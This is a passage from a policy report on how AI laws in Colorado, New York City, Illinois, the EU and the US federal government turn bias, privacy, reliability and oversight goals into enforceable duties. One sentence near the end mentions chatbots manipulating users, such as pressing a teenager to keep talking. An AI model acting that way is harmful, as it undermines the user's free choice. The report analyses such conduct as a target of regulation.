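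The attorney general and the courts would have had to decide how much disparity a careful company may tolerate, but no case reached them. The act was due to take effect in February 2026, and legislators postponed it to 30 June. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that x.AI, founded by Elon Musk, challenged the act in federal court, which temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the state's attorney general had also confirmed that he would not enforce the act that summer while its replacement was on the way. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, removing the duty of reasonable care before it took effect.

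The new statute, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), replaces the entire earlier act with duties to inform people. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that x.AI's lawsuit could delay it. A company that uses an automated tool to help decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment must give notice beforehand. If the decision goes against the person, the company must explain the decision and the tool's role in it within 30 days. The person can then ask for a review by a trained human who can overturn the decision, but the company has to offer one only "to the extent commercially reasonable."

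| Question | New York City's Local Law 144 | Colorado's 2024 act | Colorado's 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Employers and employment agencies | Developers and users of high-risk AI | Developers and users of automated decision tools |
| What must they do? | Get an audit, publish the ratios, notify candidates | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Document the tool, notify people, explain bad outcomes, offer human review |
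| What number, date or threshold applies? | Audit under a year old; notice 10 business days ahead | Yearly impact assessments; no limit on disparity | Explanation within 30 days; no limit on disparity |
| What evidence shows compliance? | The posted summary | Assessments and risk-management records | Notices, and records kept for three years |
| What follows a breach? | A fine for each day of use | Nothing, because the act never took effect | A suit by the attorney general, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

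The 2026 act is more precise than the 2024 act because it has more dates and is easier to apply, but it no longer requires anyone to look for bias. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists impact assessments among the obligations that legislators dropped. A company can now comply fully without comparing how its tool treats men and women.

Colorado's general ban on discrimination still applies, and the new statute confirms that both developers and users can be liable under the state's discrimination laws when a tool materially influences a decision. It requires courts to divide liability according to fault and voids contract terms that would shift the cost of a company's own discrimination to its business partner. New York City's law places no duty on vendors. Colorado also defines covered tools more broadly, including any whose score is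 more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The employer that gives its software 40% of the weight would have to comply in Colorado.

The legislature budgeted little for enforcement. For the fiscal year that ends in June 2027, it gave the attorney general's department $46,190 and assumed the work would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time post. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, so a rejected applicant who never receives an explanation cannot sue over that.

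### Illinois and the European Union

Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act, the state's existing civil-rights statute, has forbidden employers to use AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. It specifically bars them from using zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait, and it requires them to notify workers when they use AI for these decisions. The act imposes a duty about outcomes but sets no ratio for measuring discriminatory effects. Injured workers can file a charge with the state and later go to court, which gives judges a steady supply of cases in which to clarify the broad rule.

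The EU's AI Act regulates an earlier stage. Developers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, must examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate measures against them. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. An auditor can verify that a developer examined its data, but "sufficiently representative" has no numerical threshold until standards bodies or courts set one. In May 2026, the EU institutions reached a political agreement to delay implementation of the act.

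### The federal government changes direction

In April 2025, while states and cities were writing these rules, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, the idea behind them. The order cannot repeal the Civil Rights Act, and private plaintiffs can still sue. But Wright and colleagues had expected federal investigations to help push employers toward fairer tools, and that pressure is now much weaker.

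A second order, in July 2025, targeted "woke AI." It directs agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and it treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts what models produce. A vendor whose model fails to comply may have to pay for its removal. "Bias" in this order means political slant, which has no equivalent of the impact ratio, so a vendor cannot calculate before signing a contract whether its model is neutral enough.

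The FTC went further in July 2026 with a proposed policy statement. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the statement, the agency warns companies that designing chatbots to avoid discriminatory outputs could break the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. For example, the agency suggested that Colorado's law against AI discrimination might expose a company to federal liability. By then Colorado had repealed its duty of reasonable care, though its general discrimination law remained in force. The statement is only a proposal, but it shows how the agency interprets a statute that binds nearly every company in the country, and that may be enough to make a cautious developer stop correcting for bias.

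This argument is weaker against New York City's law than it would have been against Colorado's 2024 act, because an employer can publish a ratio without changing its software's output.

Congress has moved in the same direction. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from 2026, concentrates on catastrophic risk and does not mention discrimination or bias. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan finds the omission unsurprising because the subject had become "anathema" to Republicans, although a bipartisan House report had discussed it in the previous Congress. The usual claim that familiar harms get concrete duties while unfamiliar ones stay aspirations is close to backwards in current federal proposals.

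### The arguments over bias duties

Supporters can point to cases like one cited in Consumer Reports' *New Research*, in which a tutoring company settled with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 2023 after the agency accused it of using software that rejected women over 55 and men over 60. Applicants rarely learn that a program rejected them, let alone that it rejected others like them, so a ban that relies on individual complaints will miss most such cases, whereas an audit compares all applicants at once. The sponsors of Colorado's replacement law argued more narrowly that people turned down for a job or a home deserve to know why and to correct mistakes.

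Critics of Colorado's 2024 act objected to its broad scope, the burden on local businesses and uncertainty about how to comply, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). The last is a fair objection to any new standard, but a weaker one to the New York City rule, which includes worked tables.

The federal objection is that adjusting a model to equalize results between groups may make its output less truthful. That worry is reasonable when a chatbot answers a factual question. It is less convincing for a hiring score, which predicts a person's future work, and the employer usually never finds out how the people it rejected would have done.

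Other critics want Local Law 144 to be stronger. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who has written a book on hiring algorithms, told SHRM, an association of personnel managers, that the law is "absolutely toothless." Wright and colleagues propose that a future law cover any system that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result, and require employers to file audits in one public repository. They also suggest a minimum impact ratio, even though any figure would be arbitrary.

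The first two changes would remove most of the null compliance and cost little. The minimum ratio is harder to defend. It would add a duty to achieve an outcome, but the quickest way to meet it is to adjust scores by race or sex, which the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids for employment tests. Unless the law exempted small samples, a single decision could also put a small employer below the minimum. A safer version would have a low ratio trigger an investigation, which is how federal officials traditionally used the four-fifths mark.

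Wright and colleagues still see some value in the law as it stands, because it makes employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. Some employers have responded by no longer using the tools in New York City. That reduces algorithmic bias by definition, but it may not reduce discrimination, because those employers go back to human reviewers, and no law requires them to publish impact ratios for human decisions.

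## How is privacy turned into duties that can be enforced?

Most of the concrete privacy duties on AI companies come from laws about personal data in general. Counts of AI documents leave these laws out, so these counts make privacy look less regulated than it is. Only about a quarter of the federal AI documents that mention privacy describe detailed measures.

These laws apply to AI because they regulate what a company does with information about people, whatever technology it uses. A firm that records the geometry of customers' faces in Illinois has the same duties whether it wants to unlock doors or train an image model. California's privacy regulator removed every reference to "artificial intelligence" from its rules on automated decisions when it finished them in 2025, according to National Law Review's *California Finalizes Groundbreaking Regulations on AI, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity*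 (2025). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the change followed heavy lobbying by business groups, civil society and Governor Gavin Newsom. The rules still cover AI, but a search for the term would not find them.

### Fixed damages in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, reproduced in Justia's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2022), covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the eye, hand or face. A company must give written notice and get written consent before it collects any of these. It must also destroy the data once the purpose for collecting it has been met, or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

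Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/20* lets people sue a company that violates their biometric privacy rights. A successful plaintiff may recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual losses if they are higher, plus legal fees. The fixed sums matter because a person whose faceprint a company took without asking usually has no medical bills or lost wages to show a court. They also make class actions worthwhile for lawyers. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a class action over the face recognition in its photo-tagging feature.

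How much a company owes depends on what counts as one violation. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in *Cothron v. White Castle* that a claim arises each time a company collects or transmits biometric data without consent. If a warehouse negligently fails to get consent from 200 workers who clock in and out by fingerprint 250 days a year, it collects 100,000 scans in a year and could owe $100 million, at $1,000 per scan. The court acknowledged the potential for "annihilative liability" and left the problem to the legislature.

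In August 2024, legislators changed the formula so that repeatedly collecting the same data from the same person by the same method counts as a single violation, with at most one recovery. The same rule applies to repeated disclosure to the same recipient. The warehouse's maximum for collecting the prints falls to $200,000. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains that a federal appeals court applied the new formula to pending cases on 1 April 2026, in *Clay v. Union Pacific*. The court reasoned that the amendment changed the remedy but not what the law forbids. It also stressed that judges may award less than the maximum. Illinois appellate courts had not yet ruled on whether the new formula covers pending cases when Thompson Coburn, a law firm, wrote about the decision, so a case in state court could still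 come out differently.

The older formula was hard to defend because it could bankrupt an employer over a time clock that hurt nobody. The new one is weak against repeated violations, since an employer that has scanned a worker's finger once without consent does not increase its maximum liability for collection by doing it for five more years.

Plaintiffs are now using the act against AI products. Cesar Padilla uploaded selfies to Grok and asked for images that included a professional headshot. He alleges that the chatbot collected and kept faceprints without written consent, according to MediaPost's *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (2026). Two other suits, filed on 9 October 2026, concern food-delivery robots in Chicago. Oberoi's *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies* describes claims that Coco and Serve robots scan customers' faces and hands, and that the companies keep the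 data for AI training. Both companies deny the claims. Coco says it has collected no biometric data in Chicago, and Serve says it does not use its sensor data to identify anyone.

The robot cases will probably depend on whether a machine legally "scans" a face when it measures it to avoid a collision or hand over food. That is a narrower dispute than most AI laws would produce. Enforcement also doesn't depend on an agency having staff available, as it does under Colorado's new AI statute.

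### Rights and fines in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, relies mainly on regulators for enforcement. It gives people rights to see and correct the data a company holds about them and, in some circumstances, to have it erased. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that discovers a data breach normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator. Other duties require more judgment. A company needs a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh. Whether that interest covers training a chatbot on text from millions of people who have never heard of the company is much harder to judge than whether the company met the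 breach deadline.

In December 2024, Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, announced a €15 million fine on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reports that the Garante found OpenAI had used personal data for training before identifying an adequate legal basis and had not been open enough with users. The Garante also accused the company of failing to notify it of a March 2023 breach.

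On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision, including the fine. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the judge decided the case on jurisdiction, without examining the alleged violations. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country of a company's main European establishment normally leads cross-border cases, and for OpenAI that country is Ireland. PPC Land, a marketing news site, expects the ruling to affect how regulators across Europe handle such cases.

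The case neither clears nor condemns OpenAI, and it leaves the question of training data unresolved. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record in its subtitle, "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors". On paper, the GDPR passes the five-question test, including the question about what follows a breach. In practice, an order from the Garante in March 2023 took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about a month, until OpenAI made changes, but three years later no fine remained in force.

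### Risk assessments and opt-outs in California

California's regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act cover decisions about people as well as data. They apply to "automated decisionmaking technology", which Lowenstein (2025) explains is a tool that processes personal data and replaces, or very nearly replaces, a human in making a decision. The regulations cover a lender that automatically rejects everyone below a certain score, but probably not an employer whose manager weighs a score against an interview before deciding herself. Colorado's new statute could well cover that employer. The California definition therefore gives companies a reason to have a person consider the score and make the decision.

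The duties arrive in stages, on dates that the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) sets out:

- 1 January 2026: businesses whose use of personal data triggers a risk assessment must begin to comply.
- 1 January 2027: businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions must comply with the rules on it. These let consumers get access to information about that use and opt out of it.
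- 1 April 2028: businesses must send the agency a summary of their risk assessments and a statement that they completed them.
- 1 April 2030: the last deadline for cybersecurity audits, which applies to businesses that make less than $50 million.

A regulator can easily check an opt-out by submitting a request and seeing whether the company honors it. A risk assessment is a procedural duty, and its quality is much harder to judge from the outside, particularly since the 2028 filing consists of the company's own summary and its statement that it did the work. A careless assessment and a careful one could look much the same in that filing. If the agency wants companies to take the assessments seriously, it will have to examine the work behind some of the summaries, and it is not yet clear whether it will.

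### Forty-eight hours to remove an intimate image

Congress wrote one of the strictest privacy duties with AI in mind. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, covers intimate images shared without the consent of the person in them, including fakes made with AI. It makes it a crime for an individual to publish such an image or threaten to, and it requires platforms to let people request removal and to take the image down within 48 hours of a valid request.

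The removal rule is simpler to apply because it covers both real and fake images. A platform must remove a picture whether it is a photograph or the product of a "nudify" tool, which strips the clothes from an ordinary photo, so it doesn't need to work out which. The rule is less exact about copies. Platforms must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove identical ones, but Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) points out that nobody has settled what that means. A cropped or mirrored version may not count as identical.

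Platforms had a year to prepare before the FTC began enforcing the removal rule on 19 May 2026. A week earlier, the FTC had written to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, Reddit and X, to remind them of the deadline. On the first day of enforcement, it opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignore removal requests or provide no way to make them. The next day it sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. According to the FTC (2026), these companies appeared to have no process for requesting removal and could face civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC stated in the letters that they do not reflect a formal finding.

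The agency was still telling victims how to report platforms in late September 2026, but it does not appear to have sued or fined any platform under the 48-hour rule by then.

Prosecutors have moved faster on the criminal part, which took effect a year before the removal rule. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) summarizes a July report by the newsletter Court Watch, which found three successful federal prosecutions, each of someone who had targeted several women. Court Watch doubted that the act would work as well against a former boyfriend or classmate who makes a single image, which is likely the more common case. The removal rule may help victims in those cases more than prosecution, because it doesn't require identifying who made the image.

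Neither part makes it an offense merely to create such an image. Software that undresses people is legal under the act, and the warning letters fault the nudify companies only for lacking a removal process. Leaving an unlawful image up can cost a platform $53,088, while removing a lawful one costs almost nothing, so a cautious moderator will delete some images that the act does not cover.

### The same facts under a bill that says "respect privacy"

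If a man runs a female colleague's vacation photo through a nudify tool and posts the result on a forum, she can ask the forum to remove it under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and the forum must do so within 48 hours. Her request and the time of removal are the evidence. In its guidance to platforms, the FTC suggests giving each request a confirmation number, which makes that evidence easy to find. If the forum does nothing, the FTC can seek a penalty. All five questions have an answer, although she cannot make the FTC act.

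Suppose the only law is an AI bill of a common type, with the provision "AI systems should respect privacy." This puts the duty on software, which no one can sue. The bill does not specify whether the tool's developer, the colleague or the forum has to do anything. "Respect" might mean refusing to edit photos of real people, deleting uploads afterwards, or just publishing a privacy policy. The bill sets no deadline, no record would prove compliance, and neither she nor any official could bring a case. Changing "should" to "shall" would not fix this. The drafters would have to specify who must do what, and who enforces it.

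### Inferred, memorized and deleted data

Privacy law is clearest when a company holds a specific record, such as a fingerprint file or an image at a web address. It is harder to apply to AI models because they can reveal things about people without holding such a record.

One problem is that a model may infer something a person never disclosed, such as a customer's pregnancy from her shopping. California's privacy statute counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of a consumer. The Illinois act protects only a fixed list of biometric data, so it may not cover a program that guesses a worker's mood from his face without identifying him. Even where a law covers inferences, a person can hardly object to one she doesn't know a company has made.

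Privacy duties are harder to enforce when a model memorizes personal data. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a model so that it predicts text better, and the model can sometimes reproduce a phone number or address from its training data word for word. No single number contains the address, and Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model therefore stores no personal data. Later that year the European Data Protection Board, which brings the EU's data protection regulators together, took a stricter view. It said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it is insignificant, and that regulators must judge this case by case. The Board set no numerical threshold for "insignificant", and whether a model qualifies can change when someone invents a better method of extraction.

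The dispute matters in practice because the right to erasure applies only to personal data. If a trained model contains none, a company can comply by deleting a person's records from its files and leaving the model unchanged. If the model does contain personal data, the company has three main options, each with drawbacks. It can retrain the model without that person's data, but doing this for every request is far too expensive for a large model. It can adjust the existing model with "unlearning" methods, but these may only make the information harder to extract. Or it can filter the model's answers, which leaves the data in the model.

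Regulators have sometimes avoided the problem by ordering a company to delete the whole model. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo-app company, delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos, after accusing it of misleading them. Such an order is easy to check, but it works better when a company's entire dataset is tainted than when one user among millions wants to be forgotten. No law yet specifies a test that would show whether a model has lost what it learned about one person, so neither the user nor a regulator could easily prove that the company had failed to erase it.

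## Why do reliability rules carry numbers in some fields and adjectives in others?

Reliability should be easier to put into numbers than forgetting, because engineers have long counted how often machines fail. Aviation regulators require that a safety-critical function such as flight control fail with a probability of no more than 10^-9 per hour of operation, or once in a billion hours, as Levy and Perl (2026) explain in *Bounding the Black Box*. The EU's AI Act instead requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" from the systems it classes as high-risk. An aviation inspector and an aircraft maker can argue about whether the evidence supports the required figure, but under the AI Act an inspector and a developer would first have to agree on a figure.

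### Appropriate accuracy and acceptable risk

The Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they have a listed use, such as screening job applicants, or are part of products that already need outside safety checks under EU law, including many medical devices.

Providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, they list the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, and take measures until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who judges this, so in practice the provider decides, though an authority may disagree later. Providers must also test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which requires them to set numbers but lets them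 choose what those numbers are.

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and providers must declare the systems' accuracy levels in the instructions for use.

A declared accuracy figure is easier to enforce than the Act's adjectives. Suppose a company declares that its dosing software recommends the right dose 97% of the time, and a regulator's tests find 91%. The regulator can show that the declaration was wrong. If the company had declared 91%, the regulator would have to prove that 91% is not "appropriate" for dosing software, and the Act sets no minimum figure. A cautious company might therefore declare a lower number.

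### What the technical standards will contain

EU product laws usually state general requirements and leave the engineering detail to technical standards. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write most of these standards through their national members. Companies don't have to follow them, but those that do gain a "presumption of conformity" once the European Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the authorities must then prove that the product doesn't comply.

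The standards that the European Commission ordered are unlikely to supply the missing numbers. The *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) requested standards in ten areas by 31 August 2025. That deadline was only ten weeks after the decision's date because work under an earlier request had fallen badly behind. On accuracy, the decision requested standards that make providers "select, declare, and reliably measure" their own metrics and levels. It also allowed standards that measure particular kinds of system against "suitably defined levels", but only "where justified".

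CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) takes the same approach. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It also tells providers to take the generally acknowledged state of the art into account, which gives a regulator some basis for challenging their criteria. A provider that tolerates a 5% error rate when its competitors achieve 1% would have trouble defending that choice, but the comparison doesn't help the regulator if the whole industry has a 5% error rate.

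In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work with an exceptional measure that lets them publish a standard without a final formal vote if national members approve it at the earlier comment stage (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The two bodies then deal with any comments in the next version.

| Standard | Subject | Status |
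|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July 2026; in force as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft out for comment from May 2026 |
| EN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Separate project began on 4 August 2026 |
| EN 18229-5 | Robustness | Separate project began on 4 August 2026 |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the quality-management standard as the first one published in support of the Act. The October date comes from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The starting dates for accuracy and robustness come from the project listings in *AI trustworthiness framework*, by the German standards institute DIN. By those dates, the two standards closest to reliability are among the furthest behind. The one finished standard covers how a company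 organizes its work, so a company could follow it closely and still sell software that is often wrong.

### The 2026 delay

The high-risk rules were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed them in July, following a political agreement in May. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Its preamble attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The wording of the accuracy requirement did not change, as shown in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, which also gives the new dates.

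The delay matters beyond the new deadline because the Act can exempt products already on sale. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A maker of dosing software could release a product in July 2028 and sell it unmodified for years. Most AI products change often, so the exemption may not last long, but it gives companies a reason to release early and to describe later changes as minor.

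The argument for the delay is reasonable, because a small company can't easily prepare for an inspection when nobody has written down what inspectors will check. But the standards being drafted mostly describe how companies should choose their own thresholds, so by 2027 companies will have clearer procedures and probably few numerical limits.

### A definition of risk without a method

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, find that neither the Commission's original impact assessment nor its later guidelines give a specific method for calculating it.

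Even the probability of an error depends on what is counted. Suppose dosing software makes a dangerous error in one of every 1,000 recommendations, and a typical patient receives 30 recommendations during a hospital stay. The risk is 0.1% per recommendation but about 3% per patient. Both figures are correct, and a company that may choose will usually prefer 0.1%. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which providers use this kind of freedom to place their systems in a lower risk category and avoid obligations.

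Severity is even harder to measure, because the Act protects fundamental rights as well as health. Some legal scholars think that measuring the value of a right is a contradiction in terms. Gasiola and colleagues disagree and propose a method that considers severity first, so that a low probability can't cancel out a grave harm. They treat the choice of method as political and argue against leaving it to the companies it will classify. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* reaches a similar position through legal analysis, with criteria for adjusting safeguards such as human oversight and data governance in proportion to the risk.

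### How many tests would prove a failure rate?

Levy and Perl want regulators to publish a maximum acceptable probability of failure before anyone tests the system, along with the range of conditions in which the limit applies, such as glare or a scratched lens for a car's camera. The developer would then have to show statistically that the system stays below the limit. Levy and Perl compare the regulators' decision to setting a speed limit, which also accepts some deaths in exchange for mobility, though legislators rarely put it that way.

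In the simplest version of such a test, a system that fails each independent trial with probability p has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing n trials in a row. If it passes all n, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the p for which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05. For large n, this is close to 3/n.

| Tests passed without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
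|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One failure in 300 tests raises the bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%. The tests must also resemble real use. If all 300 test patients are adults, the bound may not hold for children.

A limit of around 1% takes little testing to verify, while aviation's limit takes an enormous amount. Showing through testing that a failure rate is below 10^-9 per hour takes about three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 100,000 cars driving day and night would need more than three years, and a software update could mean starting again.

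Levy and Perl try to get around this with two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA starts from one input that a neural network classifies correctly, such as a photo of a pedestrian, and creates many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the network's confidence in the wrong answer it scores highest. If those scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed into one, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would score highest overall, including cases too rare to appear in the sample. gRoMA repeats the process over many photos, averages the results, and adds a margin for sampling error. Neither tool needs access to the network's internals, so a regulator could test a commercial product without the company's code.

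On a small network for avoiding aircraft collisions, with about 300 artificial neurons, RoMA's estimates came within 1% of the exact answer and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. When researchers added random typing errors to text for language models, the scores often didn't follow a normal curve, and in those cases RoMA's formal guarantee doesn't hold. The estimates were still close, at 94.44% against a true figure of 94.61% in one case.

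An error of that size is small for a system that is right 94% of the time, but it is more than a million times larger than 10^-9, the limit that Levy and Perl adopt for their example of automatic emergency braking. Their margin for sampling error is also hard to shrink to that level. By Hoeffding's inequality, which they name, a margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence takes about 23,000 photos, and a margin of 10^-9 takes roughly two billion billion. The example describes a procedure and does not report results from a real braking system, so nobody has yet shown that the procedure could certify one at that level.

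The proposal is much more convincing for modest limits. A regulator could require dosing software to make dangerous errors in fewer than one in 1,000 recommendations, and a developer could test that in a few weeks. The certificate would not cover deliberate attacks, unfairness, or conditions outside the chosen range. Companies and regulators would also have to state an acceptable failure rate in public, which may appeal less to politicians than to engineers.

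### Deadlines for reporting crashes

U.S. rules for self-driving cars contain numbers but don't specify a failure rate. In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and advanced driver assistance. The order covers crashes in which the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact.

In June 2025, the agency amended the order to give companies five days, instead of one, to report a serious crash after learning of it. Serious crashes include those that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involve a pedestrian or cyclist. For fully automated systems, companies must also file monthly reports of lesser crashes if the property damage probably exceeds $1,000.

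In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise breached its reporting duty by leaving the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty, and it later admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report and paid another $500,000.

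The order requires companies to report crashes but does not limit how many they may have. It also does not require them to report how far their cars drive, which is needed to compare companies. A company with ten crashes in one million miles has a worse record than one with 40 in ten million, but it looks better in a table of crash totals. Companies also differ in how much they learn about their own crashes. A carmaker whose vehicles send it data automatically will report crashes that a carmaker without such data would miss.

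### Utah's first hundred patients

Utah approved a pilot on 5 October 2026 in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, in Becker's Hospital Review (2026), describes three stages of supervision. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can prescribe only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

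By the arithmetic above, if physicians find no bad prescriptions among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 3%. After 500 patients without an error, that bound falls to about 0.6%. This is probably good enough for acne creams, where a wrong choice usually means irritated skin, but far too weak for blood thinners. The bound also assumes that the reviewing physicians would notice a mistake and that later patients resemble the first 500. The weekly sample helps with the second assumption, since it could reveal that the system gets worse as more unusual patients arrive.

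The numbers in the pilot measure supervision. A breach would be easy to show, because a physician either approved the 73rd patient's prescription or didn't. A limit on errors would be a separate rule.

### The federal government's own AI

Federal agencies also have duties with deadlines, although they use AI in too many ways for a single accuracy figure to suit them all. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which replaced a similar Biden administration memo. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A program that flags benefit claims as fraudulent would normally qualify if officials rely on it to stop payments. The memo does not cover national security systems.

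For each high-impact use, an agency must follow seven minimum practices:

- test the system before deployment
- complete an impact assessment
- monitor performance and harmful effects
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and a fail-safe
- offer affected people a way to appeal
- consult users and the public

Agencies had one year, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had done this. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system unless it has a waiver. The agency's chief AI officer can grant a written waiver for a particular system if following a required practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days and reconsider it every year.

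The memo therefore assigns the work, sets a deadline and provides a consequence, but it doesn't require a minimum accuracy. An agency could test its fraud software, find that one flag in five is wrong, record the result, train its staff to be careful, and still comply. The April deadline required agencies to have their documents ready for the budget office, not to publish their test results. Outsiders rely mainly on the annual inventories of AI uses and on summaries of waivers, neither of which would include that error rate.

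The consequence is also weaker than it looks, because the officials who enforce the memo work for the same administration as the agencies that must follow it. A person who loses benefits can't sue under the memo, though other laws may let them challenge the decision.

### A defined task, a counted failure and an existing regulator

The AI Act's legislators had to cover software that ranks job applicants and software that controls an elevator, which have no common error rate worth writing into a statute. Utah's officials had to consider only one condition and a short list of creams. Under Levy and Perl's proposal, an authority would set a separate limit for each use, as aviation rules do for the functions of an aircraft. The Commission's request for standards allows the same approach "where justified", so choosing and defending dozens of limits is a bigger obstacle than the text of the Act.

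A numerical limit also requires failures that someone can recognize and count. A crash leaves damage, witnesses and usually an insurance claim. When software wrongly advises an official to reject an asylum claim, the rejected person may be the only one who knows, and a court may take years to agree. Even in aviation, the count depends on how failure is defined. Levy and Perl write that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under the main aviation standard. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software with a deadly design pushed the planes' noses down in response to a faulty sensor. The crashes don't count as software failures in that sense because the software worked much as its designers had specified.

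NHTSA could issue its crash order in 2021 without a new statute because Congress had long ago empowered it to demand information from carmakers and fine them. European legislators, by contrast, cited the slow creation of national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Existing oversight also distinguishes prescriptions from ordinary advice. States have licensed prescribers for generations, so a company that wanted software to prescribe had to ask Utah for permission, and the state could set conditions. A general chatbot asked which acne cream to buy may give the same recommendation as prescribing software, but no physician reviews its first hundred answers.

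## How do laws protect human autonomy and human oversight?

Legislators use "autonomy" for both a machine's ability to act without people and a person's freedom to choose, sometimes in the same code. Utah limits the first by requiring physicians to approve an AI system's first hundred acne prescriptions. A law that stops a chatbot from pressing a teenager to keep talking protects the second. California's companion-chatbot statute defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", while a 2026 statute that borrows some of its definitions forbids certain designs that impair "user autonomy".

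Human oversight and freedom from manipulation are different kinds of autonomy, and a company can respect one while neglecting the other. A chatbot's messages could be manipulative even if an employee approves every one, while a warehouse robot that nobody supervises may never influence anyone's choices.

### The European ban on manipulation

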